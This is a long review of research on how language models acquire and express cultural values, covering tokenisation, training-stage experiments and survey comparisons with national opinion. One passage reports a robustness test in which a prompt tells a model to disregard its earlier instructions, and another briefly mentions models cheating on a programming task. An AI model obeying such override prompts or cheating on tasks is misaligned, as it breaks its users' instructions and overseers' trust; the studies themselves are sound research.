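Tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens, worsens the problem. Tokenisers usually give a very frequent word its own token, so the model starts from the same representation whether the word names a dish or is an adjective. Models did worst on place names that were a single token, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names split into several tokens. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Enlarging the Arabic vocabulary to serve Arabic speakers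 better may worsen this error. The evidence for that is weaker, since the models Naous and Xu compared differ in much more than vocabulary.

Some of the apparent favouritism towards the West in this task is therefore a failure to recognise Arab names. A second task, which comes closer to measuring preference, uses sentences that suit only an Arab item and records how often the model gives a Western item a higher probability. Models usually made this mistake less often in English than in Arabic, though they did poorly on food and drink in both.

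### Nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tasks with four models in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. In sentences that suited only a local item, the models generally gave the Western item a higher probability in 30–40% of comparisons. Random choice would give 50%, so the models made only modest use of the context.

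Removing the cultural cues from the sentences raised the figure only slightly in most cases. This neutral version is the closest these studies come to testing default preference. Its results imply that in most of these languages the models favour the local item more often than not, even without a cue. However, the measure is flawed because it multiplies the probabilities of an item's tokens, so a name that the tokeniser splits into many pieces tends to score lower, whatever its culture.

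Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues suspect that it had more training text from the region, but they could not check because the corpus is closed. They instead examined the models' tokenisers and found that models whose vocabularies covered a language's script more fully tended to do better in that language.

In the extraction task, models were better at picking out Asian items than Western ones in most of the languages, the opposite of the result in Arabic. Llama and Qwen were exceptions in Vietnamese and Urdu, where they did about 14 and 5 points better on Western items, respectively. Naous and Xu's explanation for Arabic does not fully fit these results. Urdu's script might suggest the same cause, but Gemma did 21 points better on the Pakistani items in Urdu, and Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet.

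### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Zhang and colleagues argue that models encode more knowledge of values than their outputs show. If the same is true of cultural knowledge, better prompting could bring more of it out. Sahu and colleagues object that a model cannot use information that its training data never contained.

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for evidence in the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, CultureScope, starts with a model's answer to a question about everyday life in some country. They add up the activations for the nouns and verbs in that answer and insert the total into another prompt that elicits a list of cultural items. This list describes part of what the activations encode. They then discard the items least related to the question. When they inserted random noise instead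 of the activations, the lists were much less relevant.

Yu and colleagues then measured how much the lists for different countries overlapped. They call this overlap "cultural flattening", by which they mean that the model mixes up cultures, not that it loses the variation within a group. Items distinctive of China also appeared for South Korea, and items distinctive of Iran appeared for Azerbaijan. Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had only weak links to other cultures, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the models having learned little about them rather than to fairness. The score is a sum over the items found, so a culture with few items can hardly score high, which supports their explanation.

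On multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct answers for other cultures, the models got 31% to 40% right for cultures with few language resources, compared with 38% to 44% overall.

Some knowledge was present but unused. When Yu and colleagues added the decoded items to the original question, Llama-3.1's accuracy rose from 48% to 55%, and the other two models gained about 2 and 4 points. An extra instruction naming the culture made almost no difference. The gain is not conclusive evidence of unused knowledge, because adding the items also gives the model a second attempt at the question, and there was no similar improvement on Naous and Xu's extraction task. Even with the added items, the models missed nearly half the questions.

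Training on more local text can make a much larger difference. Takase and Honda report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.5 on a Japanese quiz, while a version further pretrained in Japanese scored 65.5. Across the models they tested, knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, although the fit was loose. Small models, at least, seem to have lacked much of this knowledge before the additional training.

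### From familiar items to shared values

Researchers can trace a model's answer to its training documents only when the corpus is open, so Li and colleagues' results come only from OLMo models. Researchers who use mC4 in place of a closed corpus assume that the model's developers kept roughly the same pages. Even with the right corpus, the effect of frequency is hard to isolate, because cultures that appear often in web text tend to be richer and better connected, and in Arabic the most frequent names are also the most ambiguous.

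A model can also reproduce facts about a culture's dishes without reflecting its values. Documents about kimonos may come from foreign tourists and shopkeepers, and they contain little about how Japanese people view religion or family. Japan is among the five cultures with the most memorised dishes in Li and colleagues' study, which may be related to models over-selecting it when asked to choose a country, but choosing Japan does not show that a model's answers match Japanese people's views. Sahu and colleagues found that most cultural content in training data consists of facts and general references, with much less about norms and preferences. A model could name every dish at a Mexican wake and still write the mourner a secular condolence. Researchers have to alter the training data and retrain the model to learn whether different text would change that reply.

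## Training experiments on which stage moves a model's values

The easiest way to see what each stage of training does is to compare published versions of the same model. Some developers release the pretrained model, the version after SFT and the version after preference tuning, so outsiders can put the same questions to all of them. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) did this with nine models: the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and seven SFT and chat versions made from them. The preference judgements for three of the four finished chat models came from GPT-4. The models are old now, but later experiments help explain some of the study's odder results.

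### Nine models before and after tuning

Ryan and colleagues first tested how well the models understood English as spoken by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. Each model read a transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

The pretrained models were right about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral) of the time, and their accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between dialects. SFT improved accuracy for every dialect, but most for American English. OpenChat, an SFT version of Mistral, scored 36 points higher than Mistral on American transcripts, 28 higher on Nigerian ones and 20 higher on Indian ones. After tuning, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 points. Preference tuning changed the results far less than SFT did.

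A model that fails 92% of the time has little room to do worse on one dialect than on another. The pretrained models may therefore already have understood American English best, and SFT may only have made that gap visible by teaching them to play the game.

In a second test, on opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions from international surveys that people in the US and six other countries had answered. They scored a model's agreement with each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the country's, then subtracted each other country's score from the US score. The table gives these differences for Llama 2, in percentage points.

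| American lead over | Pretrained Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. All of the pretrained models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and all of the tuned ones agreed more with Americans. Tuning hardly changed how much more the models agreed with Americans than with Germans or Australians. These shifts are modest, and the American lead can grow because a model moves toward Americans or because it moves away from everyone else. Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2, so nobody outside the company can say which training stage caused the shift in Llama 2 Chat.

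The third test used the reward model with which developers tuned OpenChat into the chat model Starling. They published both models. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Averaged over the questions, it ranked the US above every other country except Morocco (99.4% of them). The preferences were weaker than that figure suggests. The United Kingdom, which came out best among the countries in a Gallup poll of Americans, had an average rank of about 68, where a country with no advantage would average 91. But the order of countries closely matched American opinion, with a rank correlation with Gallup's results of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

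The Starling language model did not pick up these preferences. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability each model assigned to the same answers. Models built on the same pretrained model gave similar rankings, however their developers had tuned them, while Starling's ranking had little in common with that of its own reward model. Ryan and colleagues argue that a reward model can only change answers to the kinds of prompts that come up during tuning, so if no prompt asks about countries, the model keeps the preferences it had after pretraining.

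In one paper, tuning moved the models toward American opinion on survey questions but did not change their opinions about countries. Comparing released models cannot show why, because they differ in data, method and developer at once.

### The early influence of SFT data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did their own training so they could change one factor at a time. They started from four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3. They trained each on one of two SFT datasets and then applied preference tuning, saving copies of the model throughout.

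They asked the saved copies 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and religion. The questions came from PRISM, a dataset for which people in 75 countries wrote prompts about values. Each copy wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives each copy three probabilities per topic, which add up to 1.

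Bhatia and colleagues measure drift magnitude and drift time. Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers between the start and end of a training stage. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its drift magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A small drift time means the change happened early.

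SFT on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations also used to train Olmo 3, raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share on immigration by 0.38. The shift was near its peak after less than a tenth of the training (a drift time of 0.09). SFT on Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, barely changed the neutral share and raised the support share by 0.15.

The difference reflects the data. By GPT-4o's estimate, 72% of WildChat's relevant conversations were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's relevant examples were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were refusals to take a position and the rest were balanced discussions. GPT-3.5, which wrote many of those answers, tended to decline such questions. Developers use datasets like these to teach a model to follow instructions, but the model also learns when not to give an opinion.

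### How much ordinary preference data changes

Bhatia and colleagues then tuned the models on two popular preference datasets, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They compared PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally use for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a reference model. They report "minimal to no" drift, but their figures for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, are less clear. The table shows the change in support for three topics.

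| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Preference tuning changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but sometimes more than SFT on Alpaca, so its effect was not always minimal. One shift was 0.27, and even the 0.18 shift on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced on the same topic. DPO's small figures are also slightly misleading, because on immigration and climate it moved about 0.10 from neutral to opposition instead.

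Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for the smaller shifts is more convincing than their description of them as "minimal". In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance the value gap. For instance, a choice between two secular condolences doesn't teach the model whether to prefer religious ones.

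To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one where the supportive answer was always preferred and one where the opposing answer was. The next table shows results for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat. In each cell, the first number is the change in support when supportive answers were preferred, and the second is the change in opposition when opposing answers were preferred.

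| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.01 / +0.01 | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.05 / +0.04 |
| DPO | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.44 / +0.57 |
| SimPO | +0.43 / 0.00 | +0.15 / +0.02 | +0.24 / +0.02 |

When the value gap is wide, DPO can overturn the values a model learned during SFT. SimPO could strengthen support but rarely produced opposition. The results also depended on the pretrained model. When Qwen-3-4B went through the same two stages, DPO raised its opposition to climate action by only 0.08, compared with 0.57 for Llama-3-3B.

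Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. But PPO did not always preserve what SFT had taught. After SFT on Alpaca, rewarding the opposing answers raised opposition by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B in this condition, presumably by mistake, so these figures may be correct for only one of them.

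The comparison between methods has another weakness. In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, so large differences between them should come from how training was run and how far it got. Bhatia and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. These settings are common for each method, so the results are a fair guide to what developers would get from standard recipes, but weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves.

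### Reward models that start with a leaning

Pretraining also affects a model's values during preference tuning with a reward model, because the reward model inherits leanings from the language model it started as. Christian and colleagues measured how large this inherited difference is between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and how long it lasts.

Researchers used 54 phrasings of a prompt asking for the greatest or worst thing ever, and ranked the scores that each of ten reward models gave to words from a psychological dictionary. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The Llama-based models leaned toward agency and the Gemma-based models toward communion. The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations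 apart, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention.

Llama-based models prefer agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring words included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

Before any tuning, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words. Christian and colleagues also compared every pairing of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned toward "Freedom" and Gemma toward "Love", and the gap mostly widened as the models got larger.

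To find out how much preference data removes this difference, they trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed roughly 100,000 to offset most of the difference. Both datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used are much smaller than that. One pair of reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that group's training method deliberately preserves some of what the pretrained model learned.

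The difference between Llama and Gemma shows that reward models inherit values, but it is not a difference between societies, because Meta and Google are both American companies. Christian and colleagues also ran a smaller test with the Chinese model Qwen. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 comparisons. These results don't fit a simple contrast between Chinese collectivism and American individualism, because Gemma is American but leans the same way as Qwen. Three families of models are too few to link these leanings to nationality.

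### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models reflect, which word rankings don't show. The study compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. Elle paired each question with each possible answer and recorded every model's score for the pair. An exponential formula like the Bradley–Terry model's converts the scores into a distribution over the answers, which Elle compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

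The reward models best matched people from the American South with little formal education. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but agreement was weaker for some characteristics, including education (0.42).

Most people would expect a different group, and the method might explain some of the result. If a reward model scores the answers to a question almost equally, the formula gives them nearly equal shares. The model then looks closest to whichever group is most divided, whether or not it scores that group's opinions higher.

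Elle also tried describing the group in the prompt, in three ways. This seldom helped, and most of the reward models matched a group better without the description. A developer therefore can't count on fixing a reward model's leaning by describing the user in the prompt.

Elle raises the concern that tuning will pass these leanings on to chatbots, and argues that reward models with the same rankings would produce the same tuned model. But under the tuning formula, the result also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Starling is also one of Elle's seven reward models, and its preferences about countries did not carry over to the chatbot. A reward model's preferences about a subject have the most effect when the tuning prompts raise that subject.

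### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

The newest experiment, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is also the most tightly controlled. The researchers started with Pew questions whose most common answer differs between two American groups. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, with smaller sets for education and religion. The researchers had a model reword some of them and built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

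Liu and colleagues trained a Llama, a Qwen and an OLMo model, each pretrained and with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training always began with SFT, then either stopped or continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. To measure the outcome, they calculated the share of answers matching the first group's among those that matched either group's. For example, if 70% of the training examples are Democratic and 90% of the matching answers are too, training has amplified the majority.

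All five training sequences amplified the majority view on questions the training data had covered in different words. The effect was strongest after SFT alone or when DPO came last, and weakest when GRPO came last. Amplification by SFT is surprising, because a model that perfectly imitated a 70–30 mixture would answer 70–30. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead of counting only each model's most probable answer, which would exaggerate the majority. Having the models reason before they answered brought the results close to the training proportions. On questions the training data had not covered, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied about 70% of the examples.

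Liu and colleagues then tried to undo a preference. They made 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from one that never sided with the Democrats to one that nearly always did. A second round of SFT brought every version to an even score, whatever it had learned before, when 40% to 60% of the examples were Democratic. DPO on evenly split data left each version close to where it started, as the theory predicts when there is no reward gap. DPO balanced a strongly partisan model only when the other side had a clear majority in the data. Some of the training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture.

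The first stage of training also affected how easily a prompt could change a model's final answers. In one test, the prompt told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models that sided with Democrats after two stages of training, this prompt flipped 39% of the Democratic answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, and 14% if the first stage had already made it side with Democrats. A survey of the finished models would not have revealed this difference.

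Values can also spread through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions on each of three subjects (common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics), then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every case, the smaller models picked up some of their teacher's leaning, even when they were trained only on the mathematics answers or belonged to a different model family. The mathematics exercises that make up much of Olmo 3's SFT data could therefore influence its views on faith or family if a model with a leaning wrote the solutions.

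The experiment covers only American groups and multiple-choice questions, and its training sets, unlike ordinary datasets, consist mostly of opinions. Amplification persisted, though, when the researchers mixed general tasks into the opinion data.

### Why the studies name different stages

These studies seem to disagree about whether pretraining, SFT or preference tuning determines a model's values. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers varied.

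| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Stage that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Stage of training, along with developers' data and methods | Pretrained model within each family | Tuning for survey opinions; pretraining for opinions about countries |
| Bhatia and colleagues | SFT data, preference data and tuning method | Pretrained model, in each comparison | SFT, or preference tuning when the paired answers took opposite stances |
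| Christian and colleagues | Pretrained model | Preference data and settings, in the training runs | Pretraining |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixture of opinions and sequence of methods | Survey questions | SFT for resetting a preference; earlier stages persisted more under DPO and GRPO |

Christian and colleagues gave different pretrained models the same preference data, so any lasting difference had to come from the starting models. Pretraining therefore explains why two reward models still differ after identical tuning. Bhatia and colleagues studied a different question, mostly following a single pretrained model through its later stages to see when its stances changed. Their results suggest that stances change most during SFT in a typical pipeline. They also used opposing answers to test what preference tuning is capable of, and found that DPO could move a model further than SFT had.

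Tuning had its clearest effects on subjects that the tuning data covered. It had less effect on subjects the data left out, and Starling showed little sign of any effect there. A developer whose model always writes secular condolences could therefore change that with SFT examples that affirm faith, or with preference pairs that rank a religious reply above a secular one. Another 61,000 pairs that differ mainly in style probably would not change it.

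Most of these results come from small open models, because researchers need access to the intermediate versions and retraining a large model is expensive. The main evidence from larger systems concerns safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT, and compared them with the production models. The two sets of models behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful and harmless requests, and in how often they cheated on a programming task. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other model families. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and the team did not test opinions on religion, family or politics.

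None of these experiments varied only the pretraining text. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in size, design and tokeniser as well as in corpus. There is good evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on a model's values, but much less evidence about which documents cause it.

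## Survey comparisons between model answers and national opinion

Researchers usually measure which populations a model's values suit by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. This needs no access to the training data, so they can use it on closed commercial models. But the result depends on how they ask the questions, record the answers and calculate the match.

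### From answers to a score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) set out a standard procedure in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the WVS. For each question, they compared the probability that the model gave to each answer option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. They scored the similarity of the two distributions and averaged each country's scores over all the questions.

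Researchers usually weight the survey respondents so that the sample better represents the public, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes. Their methods for measuring the model's answers vary more. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, as Durmus and colleagues did. Others record a single answer, count the answers over many repetitions of the question, or ask the model to state what percentage of a population would choose each option. The last method measures what a model predicts about people, which may differ from the answer it would give a user.

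Many studies compare the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over the answer options of p × log₂(p/m).

Suppose 70% of a country's respondents answer yes and 30% no, while the model gives yes a probability of 0.2 and no 0.8. The midpoint is 0.45 and 0.55. The two terms are then

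- country: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.55) = 0.184
- model: 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.45) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.55) = 0.198

Their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.19 bits, so the similarity (1 minus the divergence) is 0.81. Many researchers first take the square root of the divergence, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, and subtract that from 1 instead. For the same answers, the distance is 0.44 and the similarity is 0.56.

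Both conventions are common. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the square root because it makes the measure a metric in the mathematical sense. *CultureBank* (2024) and Durmus and colleagues also use it. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) does not, nor do Ryan and colleagues in their comparison of models before and after tuning.

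The choice between averaging divergence and averaging distance, its square root, can change which country comes out closest. Suppose a model's divergence from country A is 0 on one question and 0.36 on another, while its divergence from country B is 0.16 on both. B is closer by average divergence (0.16 against 0.18), but A is closer by average distance (0.30 against 0.40), because taking the square root gives small mismatches more relative weight. Researchers also choose different questions from the same dataset. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that its GlobalOpinionQA scores are not comparable with those from other evaluations.

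Neither version accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that merely agrees gets the same score as one that strongly disagrees. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. On a four-point scale, the first model is a third of the maximum distance from the country and the second is the full distance.

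### Why the cultural map can give a different ranking

Each country's point on the Inglehart-Welzel map is an average, so distance on the map depends only on average answers, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on how the answers are spread.

Comparing average answers can make a country look closer to a model than it is. Suppose a question has answers 1, 2 and 3, and a model always answers 2. In country A, half the people answer 1 and half answer 3. In country B, 60% answer 2 and 40% answer 3. The average is 2 in A and 2.4 in B, so A's average matches the model's even though nobody in A gives the model's answer. The divergence from the model is 1, the maximum, for A and only 0.24 for B.

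The two methods also cover different subjects. The map uses ten questions, several of them about religion, sexuality and authority, while most of GlobalOpinionQA comes from Pew surveys on topics such as politics, media and technology. This difference matters especially for the United States, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes as more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, yet strongly self-expressive. A secular model could be closer to Finland than to the United States on the map and still agree with most Americans on Pew's questions.

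### The first large comparisons

Durmus and colleagues found that the default answers of one of Anthropic's chat models were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the model's human preference data came from North Americans, but the amount of RLHF training did not strongly affect whose opinions it matched, which surprised the researchers.

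The model's answers were also much more concentrated on one option than any population's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Country prompting ("How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?") generally moved the model's answers toward those of the named country, but it could overshoot. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia, so it was about 30 percentage points too low without the prompt and about 43 too high with it.

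Tao and colleagues used the cultural map to study five GPT models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. By default, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. With country prompting, its average distance from 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. But for 19–29% of countries, depending on the model, country prompting left the distance unchanged or increased it. For example, GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

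A default answer that is already close to Finland's leaves little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the result for Taiwan, where GPT-4o's distance started at 2.40 and rose to 3.94. Better prompts only partly solve the problem. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested handwritten and automatically optimised country prompts. The gains depended heavily on the prompt, and some countries remained difficult.

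### Four ways to bring in a country

A user may mention a country in a prompt to say where they come from, to ask the model to play a person from that country, or to ask it to predict what such a person would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares these three kinds of prompt on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It uses 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions and 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic in Jordan, Hindi in India and English in Kenya.

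The study measured the gap between each model's answer and the answers of the matching WVS respondents, using the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options. The baseline was the model's answer to a plain English prompt. The table shows how much each alternative prompt narrowed the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative values mean the answers moved further from the respondents'.

| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
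|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if you are from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from the country answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. The prediction prompt reduced GPT-5.4's gap only from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. It changed the model's answers by an average of 0.261, so much of that change did not bring them closer to the population's. Gemini's slightly higher score is less reliable because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in that condition, compared with GPT-5.4's 97%. Most of the missing answers were refusals, especially in Arabic.

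Part of the remaining gap comes from comparing a single answer with a divided population, not from model error. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one answer per model, prompt, question and language-country pair. Even a model that always chose the best single answer would have a sizeable gap. For example, if a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the gap is 0.5 whichever answer the model gives.

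"I am from Jordan" is the prompt most like something a real user might write. For GPT-5.4, this kind of statement produced only about a tenth as much improvement as asking for a prediction. The model evidently had knowledge it didn't use, as Zhang and colleagues argue of models generally, but that isn't necessarily a fault. A user who mentions their country may want the model's own assessment of whether immigration helps the economy, not their compatriots' opinion. The researchers take no position on which the model should give.

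Prediction helped most for countries whose values differ sharply from the models' defaults. Jordan showed the largest gain for three of the four models, while Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained little. GPT-5.4's gain was 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Great Britain, and Qwen's answers moved further from those of all three countries. This resembles Tao and colleagues' result for Finland. The models seem to capture large, well-known contrasts between countries but not finer differences between similar ones.

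All four models improved most on religion and science, where GPT-5.4's gap narrowed by 0.187. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

Models built for a particular language did not do better in that language. When asked for predictions in Arabic, the Arabic model Jais moved 0.022 further from the survey answers, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. YandexGPT did worse than all four large models at predicting Russian answers, although it slightly beat GPT-5.4 when the prompt asked it to play a Russian. Jais and YandexGPT have only about 8 billion parameters each, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of local training.

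### Countries that change

A model may also predict a country's survey answers badly if it has learned outdated information about that country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash with more than two decades of WVS results from 40 countries. They asked each model to state the percentage of a population that would choose each answer, repeated each request ten times, and placed the averages on a version of the cultural map.

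When the prompt named a country but no year, the models generally placed it close to its most recent surveyed position, but several years behind. When the prompts also named the years of earlier surveys, the models reproduced only part of the actual change, and showed movement in countries where there had been little. They rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country's position moves one way and then back. This last finding rests on few cases, since only seven of the 40 countries qualified as candidates for a reversal.

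### Whether the prompt's language brings its speakers' views

In the study of four prompt types, changing only the language narrowed the gap between model answers and national opinion for Gemini alone, and barely. Durmus and colleagues had already found that asking questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not make their model's answers most similar to those of people in the corresponding countries. These results bear on whether a prompt in Danish, for example, can bring out Danish values without naming Denmark, as it might if the model learned its Danish from Danes. That would help ordinary users, who seldom state their nationality.

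Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested the idea with a less direct method in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked three Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers then checked whether topics with more support in the imagined surveys also had more support in real ones.

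In Dutch, five of the six models' answers matched those of Americans better than those of Dutch people. In Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than Danes, and in Portuguese none matched Americans better than Portuguese and Brazilian people. Better language skills were associated with closer alignment in the Gemma models, but not consistently in OpenAI's. The strongest predictor of alignment was consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when the researchers repeated a topic. Even the best models reached a correlation of only about 0.4 with any population, whereas most pairs of the countries studied had correlations of 0.7 to 0.95.

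*Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, seems to contradict this. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave tests from cultural psychology to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models put more weight on the group and explained behaviour more by its context in Chinese than in English. When giving advice, GPT leaned toward an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

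In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, a comment the journal declined to publish, Sun and Wang (2025) dispute the result. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items per experiment, many more than the original study used, and found almost no overall effect of language. They could not replicate the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. Sun and Wang also made the models explain their ratings, and in one experiment told them to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. That instruction might well remove a difference that language alone would cause. Their results are better evidence that the effect depends on the test than that it doesn't exist.

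Lu and colleagues' finding, if correct, is compatible with the others. They compared a model's answers in two languages with each other, and a shift in the expected direction can still leave a model far from Chinese opinion. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested political topics in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt shifts what models treat as the neutral position. But the shifts did not follow a fixed pattern for each language, and after correction for the number of tests, they were not significantly related to the WVS answers of the language's speakers on any topic. Prompting in a language is therefore an unreliable way to obtain its speakers' views.

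### Models built in China

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown tested whether Chinese models match Chinese respondents best, as they should if a developer's nationality determined a model's values. They used Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. They then added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's. In English and with no country named, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, an average of about 11 per dimension, which was closer than GPT-5 at 76.75.

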